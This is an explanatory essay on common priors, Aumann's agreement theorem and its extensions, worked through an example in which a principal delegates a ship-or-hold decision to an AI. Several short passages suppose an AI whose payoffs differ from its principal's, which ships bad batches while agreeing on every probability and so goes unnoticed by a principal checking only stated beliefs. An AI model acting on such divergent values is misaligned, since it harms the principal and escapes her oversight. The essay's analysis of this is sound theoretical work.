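# Shared priors, disagreement and delegation between a principal and an AI

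## The question, and the concepts needed to answer it

In Bayesian accounts of belief, an agent starts with a *prior*, the probabilities it assigns to every possible state of the world before it has any information, and revises them as information comes in. Two agents who start with the same probabilities have a *common prior*. Since the late 1960s, economists and game theorists have worked out what a common prior implies for disagreement between people, and some researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) have used their results. The question here is whether an AI that starts with a person's prior can still end up disagreeing with her, and whether the shared prior is a reason to let it decide for her.

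A simple argument for letting the AI decide assumes that it starts with the principal's prior and reasons correctly. It would then reach the conclusion she would have reached from the same evidence, so its decision would be the one she would have made had she known what it knows. Much of what follows is about the premises this argument leaves out.

Most of the theory about disagreement depends on whether the parties really have a common prior. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that the reasonableness of disagreeing with others "turns crucially on the common prior assumption". Disagreement arises easily when priors differ, but is hard to defend when they are the same. A person and an AI may never have a common prior. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) calls the assumption very strong, since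 nobody can expect an AI to start with the same prior as every person it deals with on every task. He thinks a common prior is unlikely even between two humans. He also finds that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, one of the better-known formal models of alignment, relies on this assumption without stating it. In that model, a robot tries to maximise a human's reward without knowing at first what that reward is.

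### A batch of goods

One small example will serve throughout. A firm has a batch of goods ready, and the person in charge must either ship it or hold it back. The batch is good or bad, and she gives "good" a probability of 0.6. Shipping a good batch gains 1, shipping a bad one loses 2, and holding gives 0 either way. If p is the probability that the batch is good, the expected payoff from shipping is

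p × 1 − (1 − p) × 2 = 3p − 2,

which is above zero only when p exceeds 2/3. At 0.6 it comes to −0.2, so on her own information she holds.

She also has an AI with a test that passes 90% of good batches and fails 90% of bad ones. Only the AI sees the result. The numbers are invented and simple enough to check by hand.

In this theory, a *state* describes everything relevant to the question, including what the agents have observed and the facts they are trying to find out. The example therefore has four states rather than just "good" and "bad".

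| State | Prior probability |
|---|---|
| Good batch, test passes | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 |
| Good batch, test fails | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |
| Bad batch, test passes | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |
| Bad batch, test fails | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |

Sharing a prior means agreeing on all four of these numbers. Two agents who both put "good" at 0.6 can still have different priors, because they may disagree about how reliable the test is. Someone who thinks the test is no better than a coin toss would stay at 0.6 after a pass, whereas the AI's probability moved a long way.

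*Bayes' rule* is the rule for updating a prior on new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes it in two steps. The agent first sets the probability of every state that the evidence excludes to zero, then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to 1. The factor is the same for every state because evidence that is true in two states does not distinguish between them, so an agent who thought one twice as likely as the other should still think so. The resulting probabilities are the agent's *posterior*.

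Take a pass. It excludes both states in which the test fails, which leaves 0.54 for a good batch and 0.04 for a bad one. These sum to 0.58, so

P(good | pass) = 0.54 / 0.58 ≈ 0.931.

A fail leaves 0.06 for good and 0.36 for bad, and

P(good | fail) = 0.06 / 0.42 ≈ 0.143.

Shipping has an expected payoff of about 0.79 after a pass and about −1.57 after a fail. An AI with the payoffs listed above would therefore ship after a pass and hold after a fail, whereas the person, who doesn't have the result, holds every time.

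### Who can tell what

So far "information" has meant seeing or not seeing a test result. The formal version is the *information partition*, which groups together the possible states that an agent cannot tell apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates it with three diners who may or may not have barbecue sauce on their faces. Each face is clean or messy, so there are eight states. Cathy, one of the diners, can see the other two faces but not her own, so her partition has four groups of two states, and the states in each group differ only in whether she is messy.

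In the batch example, the AI's partition has two groups, one with the two states where the test passes and one with the two where it fails. The AI always knows which group contains the true state, but never which of the two states in that group is the true one. The person in charge has seen nothing, so her partition has a single group containing all four states. Each agent's posterior is the common prior updated on the group that contains the true state. Hers stays at 0.6, and the AI's moves to 0.931 or 0.143.

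So an AI can share a person's prior exactly, make no mistake, and still hold a different opinion, because it has seen evidence she has not. In this example the two are certain to differ until they talk, since the AI's posterior is never 0.6. She can know this in advance and still have no reason to change her own estimate. Before the test she expects a pass with probability 0.58 and a fail with probability 0.42. Weighted by those probabilities, the AI's two possible posteriors average 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.6, which is her current estimate. She knows that the AI will disagree with her, but not in which direction.

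The game theorist Robert Aumann used a coin for the same purpose in the example that closes *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Two people start with a uniform prior over the coin's bias, meaning that they regard every possible chance of heads as equally likely. Each then tosses the coin once in private, and the results of these tosses are the only difference in what they know. The one who sees heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who sees tails puts it at 1/3.

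The outcome when they do talk depends on *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge between two agents when both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every student in a class has heard separately that the instructor will be late, and each may think she is the only one who knows. Once somebody says it aloud to the class, everyone knows that everyone knows, and the fact becomes common knowledge even though no one has learned anything new about the instructor.

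The AI's posterior about the batch can likewise be known to both parties without being common knowledge. Suppose the AI writes its posterior to a log, and the person in charge reads the log without the AI knowing. Both now know the posterior, but the AI does not know that she knows it. If the AI instead reports 0.931 to her directly, and each trusts the other and knows that the other does, the posterior becomes common knowledge. The distinction matters because Aumann's theorem, which rules out known disagreement between agents with a common prior, requires common knowledge of the posteriors.

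### Principal, AI and delegation

In economics, a *principal* is a person on whose behalf someone else acts. A client is the principal of her financial adviser, and the person in charge of the batch is the principal of the AI. A decision is good or bad according to how well it serves the principal's aims, as measured by her payoffs.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) sets out the formal version for a human principal and an AI. A decision problem is a set of options, each with a payoff in every state. In the batch problem, the options are ship and hold. If the principal chooses for herself, she takes the option with the highest expected payoff according to her own beliefs. If she delegates, the AI takes the option with the highest expected payoff according to its beliefs, which can differ between states. When she decides whether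 to delegate, she usually does not know what the AI will believe, so she is comparing a fixed choice of her own with a rule that yields different choices in different states. In the batch problem, the fixed choice is "hold", and the rule is "ship after a pass, hold after a fail".

*Delegation* means letting the AI choose the action. An AI that reports 0.931 and waits has only given advice, and the principal can still hold the batch if she distrusts the report. If the AI has authority to ship, it sends the goods out before she hears any number. With one batch the difference may hardly matter, since a principal who shares the AI's prior and believes its report would reach the same posterior and make the same decision. It matters when there are thousands of batches and no time to read reports, which is presumably why anyone would want to delegate. How much the principal gains by delegating,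 and under what conditions, needs a separate calculation.

Herrmann and colleagues model both parties as Bayesians who maximise expected payoff. They grant that this idealisation rarely holds in practice, least of all for systems built from neural networks, whose preferences can be circular or change with the context. They defend the model as a benchmark, arguing that if delegation is already difficult to justify when both parties reason transparently and well, it will be no easier to justify with opaque systems.

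### Same prior, same information, same values, accurate prior

Saying that an AI "starts from my beliefs" can refer to several different conditions, and people often use an argument for one as an argument for another. The papers in this batch can be used to distinguish them.

**Same prior and same information.** In a passage from *Are Disagreements Honest?* that Econlib reproduces, Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson explain common priors as the condition that two people would believe the same thing given the same information. People can meet this condition while having different information and different beliefs, as the AI at 0.931 and the principal at 0.6 do. They can also have the same information but different priors. Suppose the principal sees the test result too, and the AI has a prior of 0.1 for "good" instead of 0.6, with the same view of the test. Both see a pass. The principal goes to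 0.931 and wants to ship. The AI has 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for a good batch and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for a bad one, so it goes to 0.5 and wants to hold. Exchanging test results can't explain this difference, because both have already seen them all. John Harsanyi, whose work on games stands behind most later use of common priors, held that such a difference has no rational basis and that differing probabilities should always trace back to differing information. Aumann took the point seriously but did not regard it as settled.

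**Same prior and same values.** Two parties can share a prior and still have different values, because a prior covers only what is likely. Suppose an AI shares all four of the principal's prior probabilities but loses only 0.1, by its own payoffs, when a bad batch goes out. After a fail it puts "good" at 0.143, exactly as she would. Its expected payoff from shipping is 0.143 − 0.086, a little above zero, so it ships. Her expected payoff from shipping is −1.57. A principal who monitors the AI by checking its stated probabilities would miss this conflict, because the two agree about the goods. Delegation can still be sensible when values differ. Herrmann and colleagues point out that many people leave their investments to an adviser whose fees they would rather not pay, because the adviser's competence is worth more to them than the fees. They also distinguish a further factor, reach, which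 is the range of actions open to the AI. An AI with options that the principal lacks will face different decisions from hers, and some of those may be worse. The batch example sets reach aside by giving both parties the same two options.

**A shared prior and an accurate prior.** A prior is accurate when it matches the real frequencies or chances in the cases where the agent uses it. Bayes' rule does not guarantee accuracy. The rules of probability do exclude some sets of beliefs as incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesianism describes an agent who gives a proposition 0.75 and its negation 0.30, and who would therefore pay $105 for a pair of bets that returns $100 whatever happens. But 0.6 and 0.1 are both coherent priors for a good batch. Some coherent priors even lead an agent that has seen a hundred black ravens in a row to predict that the next one will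 not be black. Bayesians have long disagreed about what else a prior must satisfy. Subjective Bayesians accept every coherent prior. Objective Bayesians also require a prior to be free from bias, which means roughly that an agent must spread its probability evenly over certain possibilities unless it has a reason not to.

The principal and the AI can agree and both be wrong. Suppose both start with a probability of 0.6 that a batch is good, when only one batch in ten is. After a pass, both raise that probability to 0.931 and have complete confidence in each other's estimate. But half the batches that pass are bad, and shipping a batch that passes loses 0.5 on average. The AI with a prior of 0.1, which wanted to hold after the same pass, would have been right, but a principal who insisted on an AI with her own prior would never have heard from it.

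## Why agents with one prior cannot knowingly disagree

In the batch example, the AI had the same prior as the principal but a different opinion, because it had seen a test result and she had not. Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if they are based on different information. He published the result with some diffidence, because he thought it was mathematically trivial once one had the right framework. Much of the work is in building that framework, especially in defining exactly what "everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on" means.

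### The proof

The set S starts with the true state and every state that the AI cannot tell apart from it. The next step adds every state that the principal could not tell apart from one already in S. The steps keep alternating between the AI and the principal until neither adds any more states. Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, describes this as zigzagging between the two partitions.

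S is the smallest event that is common knowledge. The AI knows a fact when the fact holds in every state the AI considers possible. It knows that the principal knows the fact when the fact also holds in every state she might consider possible, given what the AI has seen. Each further "knows that" adds one more step of the zigzag, so a fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds throughout S. S also consists of whole groups, or cells, from each agent's partition, because the zigzag includes all of any cell it reaches.

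Let A be an event, such as the batch being good. Let q be the AI's posterior for A and r the principal's, and suppose both are common knowledge.

1. The AI's posterior must be q in every state of S. Otherwise its value would not be common knowledge.
2. S consists of whole cells of the AI's partition. In each cell C, the AI's posterior is the prior conditioned on C, so P(A and C) = q × P(C).
3. Adding these equations over all the AI's cells in S gives P(A and S) = q × P(S), so q = P(A | S).
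4. The same steps with the principal's cells give r = P(A | S).

Both posteriors equal the prior conditioned on S, so q = r. This conclusion needs the common prior, because P(A | S) is the same number for both agents only if P is the same. The third step is a kind of averaging. If an agent's estimate would be q whichever cell it was in, its estimate must also be q when it knows only that it is in one of those cells.

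In the batch example, S contains all four states before the AI reports anything, because the principal can't tell any of them apart. Her posterior in all four is 0.6, the same as the prior. The AI's posterior is 0.931 in two states and 0.143 in the other two, so it isn't common knowledge and the theorem doesn't apply. Once the AI openly reports 0.931 and she trusts the report, S shrinks to the two states in which the test passes, and both agents' posteriors are 0.54 / 0.58 ≈ 0.931. The proof doesn't favour either agent, and she moves all the way to the AI's posterior because she had no evidence of her own.

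### Knowing each other's posteriors is not enough

Aumann gave an example with four equally likely states in which two agents know each other's posteriors and still disagree. Call the agents Alice and Bob, number the states 1 to 4, and let the event be {1, 4}.

| True state | Does the event occur? | Alice's cell | Alice's posterior | Bob's cell | Bob's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | {1, 2} | 1/2 | {1, 2, 3} | 1/3 |
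| 2 | No | {1, 2} | 1/2 | {1, 2, 3} | 1/3 |
| 3 | No | {3, 4} | 1/2 | {1, 2, 3} | 1/3 |
| 4 | Yes | {3, 4} | 1/2 | {4} | 1 |

Suppose the true state is 1. Alice knows that Bob's posterior is 1/3, because it is 1/3 in both states she considers possible. Bob knows that Alice's is 1/2, because it is 1/2 in every state. But Bob cannot rule out state 3, and in state 3 Alice could not rule out state 4, where Bob would be certain of the event and his posterior would be 1. Bob therefore does not know that Alice knows his posterior, so their posteriors are not common knowledge.

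The zigzag from state 1 first reaches {1, 2}, then state 3 through Bob's cell and state 4 through Alice's, so S is the whole set of states. Alice's posterior is constant across S and equals the event's prior probability, as the proof requires. Bob's posterior varies across S, although its average is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2.

### What the theorem needs

If the principal and the AI openly disagree, at least one of the theorem's three main conditions does not hold.

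The first is the common prior. In the earlier case, the AI started at 0.1 and the principal at 0.6. After both saw the test pass, the AI was at 0.5 and the principal at 0.931. They can keep announcing these numbers to each other without contradicting the theorem, because each conditions a different prior on the same S. Whether rational agents should ever have different priors is a separate dispute.

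Both agents must also update by Bayes' rule, and each must be sure that the other does. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree about probabilities. He did not think this was conclusive evidence against common priors, because such people may suspect each other of systematic errors like those documented by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Similarly, a principal who thinks her AI overreacts to test results can openly disagree with it, even if they share a prior.

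Finally, the posteriors must be common knowledge, and they aren't if the principal suspects that the AI's report is false.

The proof also seems to assume that each agent knows what the other can observe. Aumann argued that this assumption does not limit the result, because a full description of a state includes how each agent gets its information. If the principal is unsure whether the AI ran the test, we can add states in which it did not. This makes the common prior assumption more demanding, because the principal and the AI must also agree on how likely the AI was to run the test.

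The agents do not need to have the same evidence or explain their reasons. Suppose Bob's partition in the four-state case were {1, 3} and {2, 4}. His posterior would then be 1/2 in every state, as Alice's is, and both posteriors would be common knowledge even though he and Alice had observed different things and never spoken. Leifer and Duarte (2022) point out more generally, in *Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, that agents in this model can have common knowledge without communicating.

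When agents talk, even an opinion given without reasons can carry a lot of information. In the passage that Econlib reproduces, Cowen and Hanson describe another person's opinion as a powerful summary of everything that person knows. Aaronson points out that this is in tension with the usual advice to judge a claim by its arguments rather than by who makes it. A principal can apply the theorem without understanding how the AI reached 0.931, but she must be sure that the AI reached it from their common prior by correct updating, which may be just as hard to establish.

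### Comparisons and ranges

People and AI systems often know only roughly what the other thinks. The averaging argument still works if their only common knowledge is that the AI's posterior is at least as high as the principal's. Averaged over S, each agent's posterior equals P(A | S), so the two averages are the same. If the AI's posterior is never below the principal's in S, the two must therefore be equal throughout S, provided that every state has positive probability.

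Bonanno and Nehring (1997) point out in *Agreeing to Disagree: A Survey* that it can be common knowledge that one agent has a particular estimate and that the other's is different. In the batch example, both parties know before the AI reports that its posterior isn't 0.6, and each knows that the other knows this. But it can't be common knowledge that the AI is the more optimistic of the two.

*Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) also shows that if two agents share a prior and it is common knowledge that each agent's posterior lies in a given range, the two ranges must overlap. So it could never be common knowledge that the principal's probability for "good" is below 0.5 while the AI's is above 0.9. It could be common knowledge that hers is between 0.5 and 0.8 and the AI's is between 0.7 and 0.95, and their actual probabilities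 could still differ within those ranges.

Sometimes only a combination of opinions is public, such as a market price. Bonanno and Nehring report a theorem of Richard McKelvey and Talbot Page for this case. Suppose an aggregate of the agents' posteriors rises whenever any of them rises, in a suitably regular way. If the aggregate is common knowledge, all the posteriors must be equal.

### Near-certainty instead of common knowledge

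Common knowledge requires certainty at every level, but real channels always leave some doubt. A report can get lost, or its recipient may not be sure that the sender knows it arrived. The theorem would be of little use if agreement required complete certainty.

*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) replaces knowledge with belief of at least a given strength. An agent *p-believes* an event if it gives the event a probability of at least p. An event is *evident p-belief* if everyone p-believes it whenever it occurs. A claim is *common p-belief* in a state if the state belongs to an evident p-belief event throughout which everyone p-believes the claim.

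Monderer and Samet proved that if the agents' posteriors for an event A are common p-belief, they differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman halved the bound to 1 − p in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs* (1996). His proof takes, for each agent, the set of states in which that agent p-believes the evident event. The overlap of the two sets makes up at least a fraction p of each. If m is the probability of A within the overlap, each agent's posterior must lie between pm and pm + (1 − p), so the two posteriors differ by at most 1 − p.

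Neeman also showed that this bound is the best possible in general. With p = 0.9, his example has three states with probabilities 1/11, 9/11 and 1/11, and an event that occurs in the first two. Alice learns only whether the state is 3, and Bob learns only whether it is 1. In state 2, Alice is certain of the event, while Bob gives it a probability of 0.9. Each of them also gives state 2 itself a probability of 0.9. Since they have this pair of posteriors only in state 2, the posteriors are common 0.9-belief there, and they differ by 0.1, the most the bound allows.

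In the batch problem, a gap of 0.01 between two posteriors changes the expected payoff from shipping by 0.03. If the posteriors of the principal and the AI are common 0.99-belief, they can disagree about the value of shipping a batch by at most this amount. They may still choose differently, since the principal would hold the batch at a posterior of 0.66 and the AI would ship it at 0.67, but each would estimate that the other's choice lowers the expected payoff very little.

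This robustness holds for common p-belief but not for the weaker condition that Stephen Morris calls iterated p-belief, in which each agent p-believes the claim, p-believes that the other p-believes it, and so on through every level. Morris shows that, however close p is to 1, some events are almost certain to be iterated p-belief but are never common r-belief, even for values of r only a little above 1/2. So it is not enough for a principal and an AI to be 99% sure at every level. There has to be an event, such as an open report over a reliable channel, that both of them almost always recognise when it happens.

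Pawlowitsch and colleagues build their version around such an event, with two error terms. The first, δ, limits how far each agent's best guess about whether the event has happened can differ from the truth, as a fraction of the event's probability. The second, ε, is the share of the event in which the claim about the posteriors is false. As long as 3δ + 2ε is no more than 1, the posteriors differ by at most (2δ + ε) / (1 + δ), which is about 0.03 when both errors are 0.01. Their version also covers continuous quantities and noisy communication, whereas earlier results of this kind applied to countable sets of states.

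### Agents who are not Bayesian

Leifer and Duarte found that the theorem also holds for update rules other than Bayes' rule, as long as an agent's possible posteriors, weighted by how likely it is to reach them, average to its prior. For example, an agent that thinks it may have hallucinated its evidence might move only part of the way from its prior to the Bayesian posterior. With a 20% chance of hallucination, the AI would go from 0.6 to about 0.865 after a pass and to about 0.234 after a fail, and the weighted average is still 0.6. Two agents with the same prior cannot openly disagree if both use this rule, but they can if only one does. Leifer and Duarte also extend the result to agents who describe their uncertainty with quantum states, although earlier papers had reached the opposite conclusion using a different update rule.

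As Bonanno and Nehring explain, Dov Samet proved that the theorem also holds for agents who fail to notice that they don't know something. What these agents take themselves to know must still be true.

Jonathan Cave and Michael Bacharach proved a more general result that does not use probabilities. Their agents all follow the same decision procedure, a rule that assigns an action to every possible body of information. The procedure must satisfy the *sure-thing principle*: if an agent would take the same action whichever of several mutually exclusive things it learned, it must also take that action when it knows only that one of them is true. This is the averaging step of the proof, applied to actions. If the agents' intended actions are common knowledge, those actions must be the same.

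Bonanno and Nehring retell a story that Aumann credited to Bacharach. Two detectives trained at the same police school investigate a murder separately, under orders not to share information. The night before they must decide whom to arrest, they tell each other their choices but not their clues. If they follow the same procedure and it satisfies the principle, they arrest the same person.

For the batch, this would mean that the AI could announce "ship" instead of reporting a probability. If it and the principal chose actions by the same procedure, and their intentions became common knowledge, those intentions would have to match. But such a procedure depends on payoffs as well as beliefs. The AI that loses only 0.1 on a bad batch follows a different procedure from the principal's, so the two can openly intend different things while agreeing on every probability.

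Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum objected that the principle in Bacharach's proof is much stronger than the story suggests. Their counterexample has three suspects, A, B and C. A detective who has ruled out exactly one suspect arrests whichever of the other two comes first in the alphabet, and a detective who has ruled out nobody makes no arrest. Columbo has ruled out C, so he plans to arrest A, and he tells Maigret, who has no clues. Maigret can infer that Columbo has ruled out B or C, but not which, so all three remain suspects and he still makes no arrest. The two detectives openly disagree even though they follow the same sensible-looking procedure. To exclude such cases, the procedure must also give consistent answers for bodies of information that, in Moses and Nachum's view, no detective could have. An agent that maximises expected payoff from a single prior meets this requirement automatically.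 An AI that follows rules of thumb may not, even if the principal follows the same rules.

### Bets between agents with one prior

If two people can't openly disagree about a probability, they shouldn't be able to agree on a bet about it either. Both will accept a bet only if each expects to gain from it. Suppose it were common knowledge that Alice and Bob both expect to gain. Then the bet's average value over S, under their common prior, would have to be positive for each of them. That is impossible, because whatever one gains the other loses.

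Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved a general version for trade. Their traders are risk-averse or risk-neutral and have already made every exchange that could benefit one of them without hurting another. Each then receives private information. If it is common knowledge that a proposed trade is feasible and acceptable to everyone, then everyone is indifferent to it, and if the traders are strictly risk-averse, no trade takes place. The proof is by contradiction. If some trader strictly preferred the trade, the traders could have agreed beforehand to make it whenever the commonly known event occurred. That agreement would have benefited someone without hurting anyone else, but they had already made every such exchange.

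A one-dollar bet illustrates the role of common knowledge. The bet's outcome is related to a signal from 1 to 5, and the table gives their joint probabilities.

| Signal | Alice wins | Bob wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Alice learns only whether the signal is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}. Bob learns only whether it is in {1}, {2, 3} or {4, 5}. Suppose the signal is 3. Alice knows that it is 3 or 4, so her chance of winning is 0.20 / 0.30 = 2/3. Bob knows that it is 2 or 3, and his chance of winning is also 2/3. Both accept if they consider only their own information, and they still accept if each also checks whether the other would want the bet. Alice can work out that Bob would put his chance at 2/3 if the signal were 3 and at 5/9 if it were 4. He would accept in either case, so she learns nothing from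 his acceptance.

Each agent's apparent advantage disappears when they reason further. Bob would refuse at signal 1, where he loses four times out of five. So if Alice has seen {1, 2} and Bob accepts, she knows the signal is 2, which is bad for her, and she should refuse. By the same reasoning, Bob should refuse when he has seen {4, 5}. Alice is then willing to bet only at 3 or 4, and Bob only at 2 or 3, so the bet can take effect only at signal 3, where each has an even chance. Two agents who are even slightly risk-averse will refuse it, although each at first seemed to have a 2/3 chance of winning.

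The no-trade theorem does not need a fully common prior. The traders may disagree about how likely the outcomes are, as long as they agree on how likely each signal is given each outcome. The principal who starts at 0.6 and the AI that starts at 0.1 meet this condition because they agree about the test. They have good reason to bet on the batch before the test, since they disagree about the goods. But once they have made every bet they both want, a result that only the AI sees gives them no reason to make another.

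## How agreement is reached, and what it can leave out

Aumann's theorem applies to opinions that are already common knowledge, but it doesn't explain how two agents with a shared prior and different opinions would reach that point. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) studies a simple process in which the agents take turns announcing their posteriors for an event, without giving reasons. After each announcement, the listener rules out every state in which the speaker would have announced a different number, updates on the remaining states, and announces the new posterior.

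With finitely many states, this exchange always ends with both agents holding the same posterior. Aaronson explains why in his 2015 talk on the theorem. If the listener learns anything from an announcement, at least one cell of the listener's partition splits. Bayesians never forget, so the pieces never rejoin, and only finitely many splits are possible. Once the announcements stop splitting cells, both posteriors are common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

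### Two tests on one batch

So far the principal has had no evidence of her own about the batch, and she adopted the AI's posterior. Suppose she now has a test too. Like the AI's test, it passes 90% of good batches and fails 90% of bad ones, and the two tests' errors are independent. There are now eight states.

| AI's test | Principal's test | Prior: good batch | Prior: bad batch | P(good) given both results |
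|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 0.486 | 0.004 | 0.992 |
| Pass | Fail | 0.054 | 0.036 | 0.600 |
| Fail | Pass | 0.054 | 0.036 | 0.600 |
| Fail | Fail | 0.006 | 0.324 | 0.018 |

Suppose the AI's test passes and the principal's fails. Before they talk, the AI's probability is 0.931 and hers is 0.143. The AI announces 0.931, and she infers that its test passed, since it would have announced 0.143 after a fail. Together with her own result, this leaves only the second row of the table, which gives her a probability of 0.054 / 0.090 = 0.6. She announces 0.6. She would have announced 0.992 after a pass, so the AI infers that her test failed and also moves to 0.6. Both agents are back at the prior because the tests are equally reliable and their results cancel out. They hold the batch, since 0.6 is below 2/3.

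The agents have not averaged their opinions, which would have put them at 0.537. If both tests had passed, both agents would have started at 0.931 without knowing that they agreed, and hearing each other's opinion would have raised them both to 0.992. Averaging would have left them at 0.931.

Before the first test, the AI's possible posteriors averaged to the principal's estimate. Now her possible replies average to the AI's estimate. After a pass, the AI expects her to reply 0.992 with probability about 0.845 and 0.6 with probability about 0.155, which averages to its own 0.931. Hanson showed that this holds whenever the agents share a prior. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, illustrates it with a conversation about quantum computers. Bob puts the chance of useful ones by 2050 at 5%, and Alice answers that she puts it at 90%. Most people in her place would expect him to go up to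 10% or 15% out of politeness. If they are Bayesians with a common prior, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average.

A principal could check an AI that supposedly shares her prior by trying to predict how its next figure will differ from hers. If she can regularly predict that it will be lower, then either their priors differ or at least one of them is updating wrongly or reporting dishonestly.

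### When nobody seems to be moving

In the four-state example, Alice and Bob knew each other's posteriors and still disagreed. The same example shows that an unchanged opinion can reveal information. The event was {1, 4}. Alice could tell only whether the state was in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and Bob could tell only whether the state was 4. Suppose the true state is 1 and they now announce their posteriors in turn.

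| Announcement | States an outsider still considers possible |
|---|---|
| Alice: 1/2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Bob: 1/3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Alice: 1/2 | 1, 2 |
| Bob: 1/2 | 1, 2 |

Alice announces 1/2 twice, and the second announcement changes Bob's mind. If the state were 3, Alice would have known that the event had not occurred once Bob had ruled out state 4 for her, and she would have announced 0. She repeated 1/2, so Bob can rule out state 3.

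Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that, for any number n, one can construct a case in which both agents repeat the same conflicting posteriors for n − 1 steps and then agree at step n. Aaronson's talk includes a well-known puzzle of the same kind. A hundred children all have muddy foreheads, and each can see every forehead but their own. Their teacher announces that at least one forehead is muddy, then repeatedly asks anyone who knows that theirs is muddy to stand up. Nobody stands the first 99 times, and on the 100th they all do. Each time nobody stands, the minimum number of muddy foreheads that is common knowledge goes up by one.

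If the AI repeats 0.9 after the principal objects, she cannot conclude that it ignored her or that the conversation is over. *Rational dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) treats a dialogue as ended only when neither party will change their mind at any later point, so a few rounds without a revision don't show that it has ended.

### Agreeing without finding the answer

When the principal and the AI settled on 0.6, they had learned each other's test results, so their agreement used everything either of them knew. Agreement can also leave information out. Suppose Alice and Bob each see the result of a separate fair coin toss, and the question is whether the two results differ. Whatever they see, both put the probability at 1/2. They agree before anyone speaks, their agreement is common knowledge, and announcing their probabilities any number of times will not change it. But if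 they told each other what they had seen, they would know the answer.

The same thing can happen with goods. Suppose a batch consists of two boxes of gloves, each equally likely to be all left-handed or all right-handed, and the batch is good only if the boxes differ. The AI has looked in one box and the principal in the other. They satisfy every condition of Aumann's theorem, and they agree that the batch has a 0.5 probability of being good. At that probability the expected payoff from shipping is −0.5, so they hold every batch and earn nothing. If they told each other which gloves they saw, they would ship the good half of the batches and earn 0.5 per batch on average.

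Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis argued that such cases are rare. In their model, with probability 1, a single step of the exchange brings the agents to the posterior they would have reached by sharing their information directly. A small change to the glove example shows why. If the principal's box has a 0.51 probability of being left-handed, the AI will announce 0.51 when its own gloves are right-handed and 0.49 when they are left-handed, so she can work out what it saw. With most priors, different observations lead to slightly different posteriors, so an exact posterior reveals the observation.

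But this depends on the agents calculating and reporting their posteriors exactly. If the AI rounded its figure to the nearest 10%, the principal would learn nothing from it. The AI's estimate is within 0.01 of hers even before the AI reports it, which would ordinarily count as agreement. Real agents can at best agree approximately, so the problem is more common for them than the mathematics of exact posteriors suggests.

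### When agreement does imply accuracy

Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, looked for a condition that rules out cases like the gloves. They call an estimate accurate if it is close to what the agents would believe after pooling all their information. That pooled estimate can still be far from the real frequencies if the shared prior is wrong.

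The glove observations are *complements*: each is worthless alone and decisive in combination with the other. Two observations are *substitutes* if each is worth less to someone who already has the other. Frongillo and colleagues measure the worth of an observation by how much it reduces the expected squared error of an estimate. Write Y for the quantity in question, σ for the AI's observation and τ for the principal's. The basic condition is

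E[(Y − E[Y | τ])²] − E[(Y − E[Y | σ, τ])²] ≤ E[(Y − E[Y])²] − E[(Y − E[Y | σ])²].

The left side is the value of the AI's observation to someone who already knows the principal's observation, and the right side is its value to someone who knows neither. In the example of two tests on a batch, the left side is about 0.036 and the right side is about 0.151, so the condition holds. In the gloves example, the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0, so it fails.

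The full condition, called *rectangle substitutes*, also requires the inequality to hold when the AI's possible observations are narrowed to any subset and the principal's to any subset, because each announcement in a conversation narrows them in this way. When each agent's test can only pass or fail, narrowing adds no new way to violate the condition, so the two tests on a batch meet it in full.

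Their theorem assumes rectangle substitutes. If a quarter of the mean squared gap between the agents' estimates is at most ε, then each estimate has a mean squared distance of at most 10ε^(1/3) from the estimate based on their pooled information. This bound holds however the agents came to agree and however little they told each other.

The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into short intervals, placed so that the two estimates nearly always fall into the same one. Bob would then learn very little from hearing which interval Alice's estimate is in. The rest of her information can't much improve the estimate of an outsider who knows only the interval, since it can move that estimate only within the interval. Under the substitutes condition, it would improve Bob's estimate no more than the outsider's. So almost nothing that Alice knows could still change Bob's estimate much, and his estimate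 must already be close to the pooled one.

The guarantee is weak in practice. To keep the mean squared distance from the pooled estimate below 0.01, ε must be one billionth, which means the agents' estimates typically differ by about 0.00006. If they typically differ by 0.063 or more, the bound is at least 1 and rules nothing out. Many pairs of agents will do much better than this worst case, as the principal and the AI do with their two tests. But if the principal and the AI are a few percentage points apart, she can't infer from the theorem alone that they have combined what each of them knows.

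If the condition fails by at most δ on average, in a sense that Frongillo and colleagues define, the error bound rises by only δ. They also found that agents who meet the condition and come close to agreement stay fairly close. Aaronson had noted that without the condition, two agents can nearly agree for many rounds and then disagree sharply in the next one.

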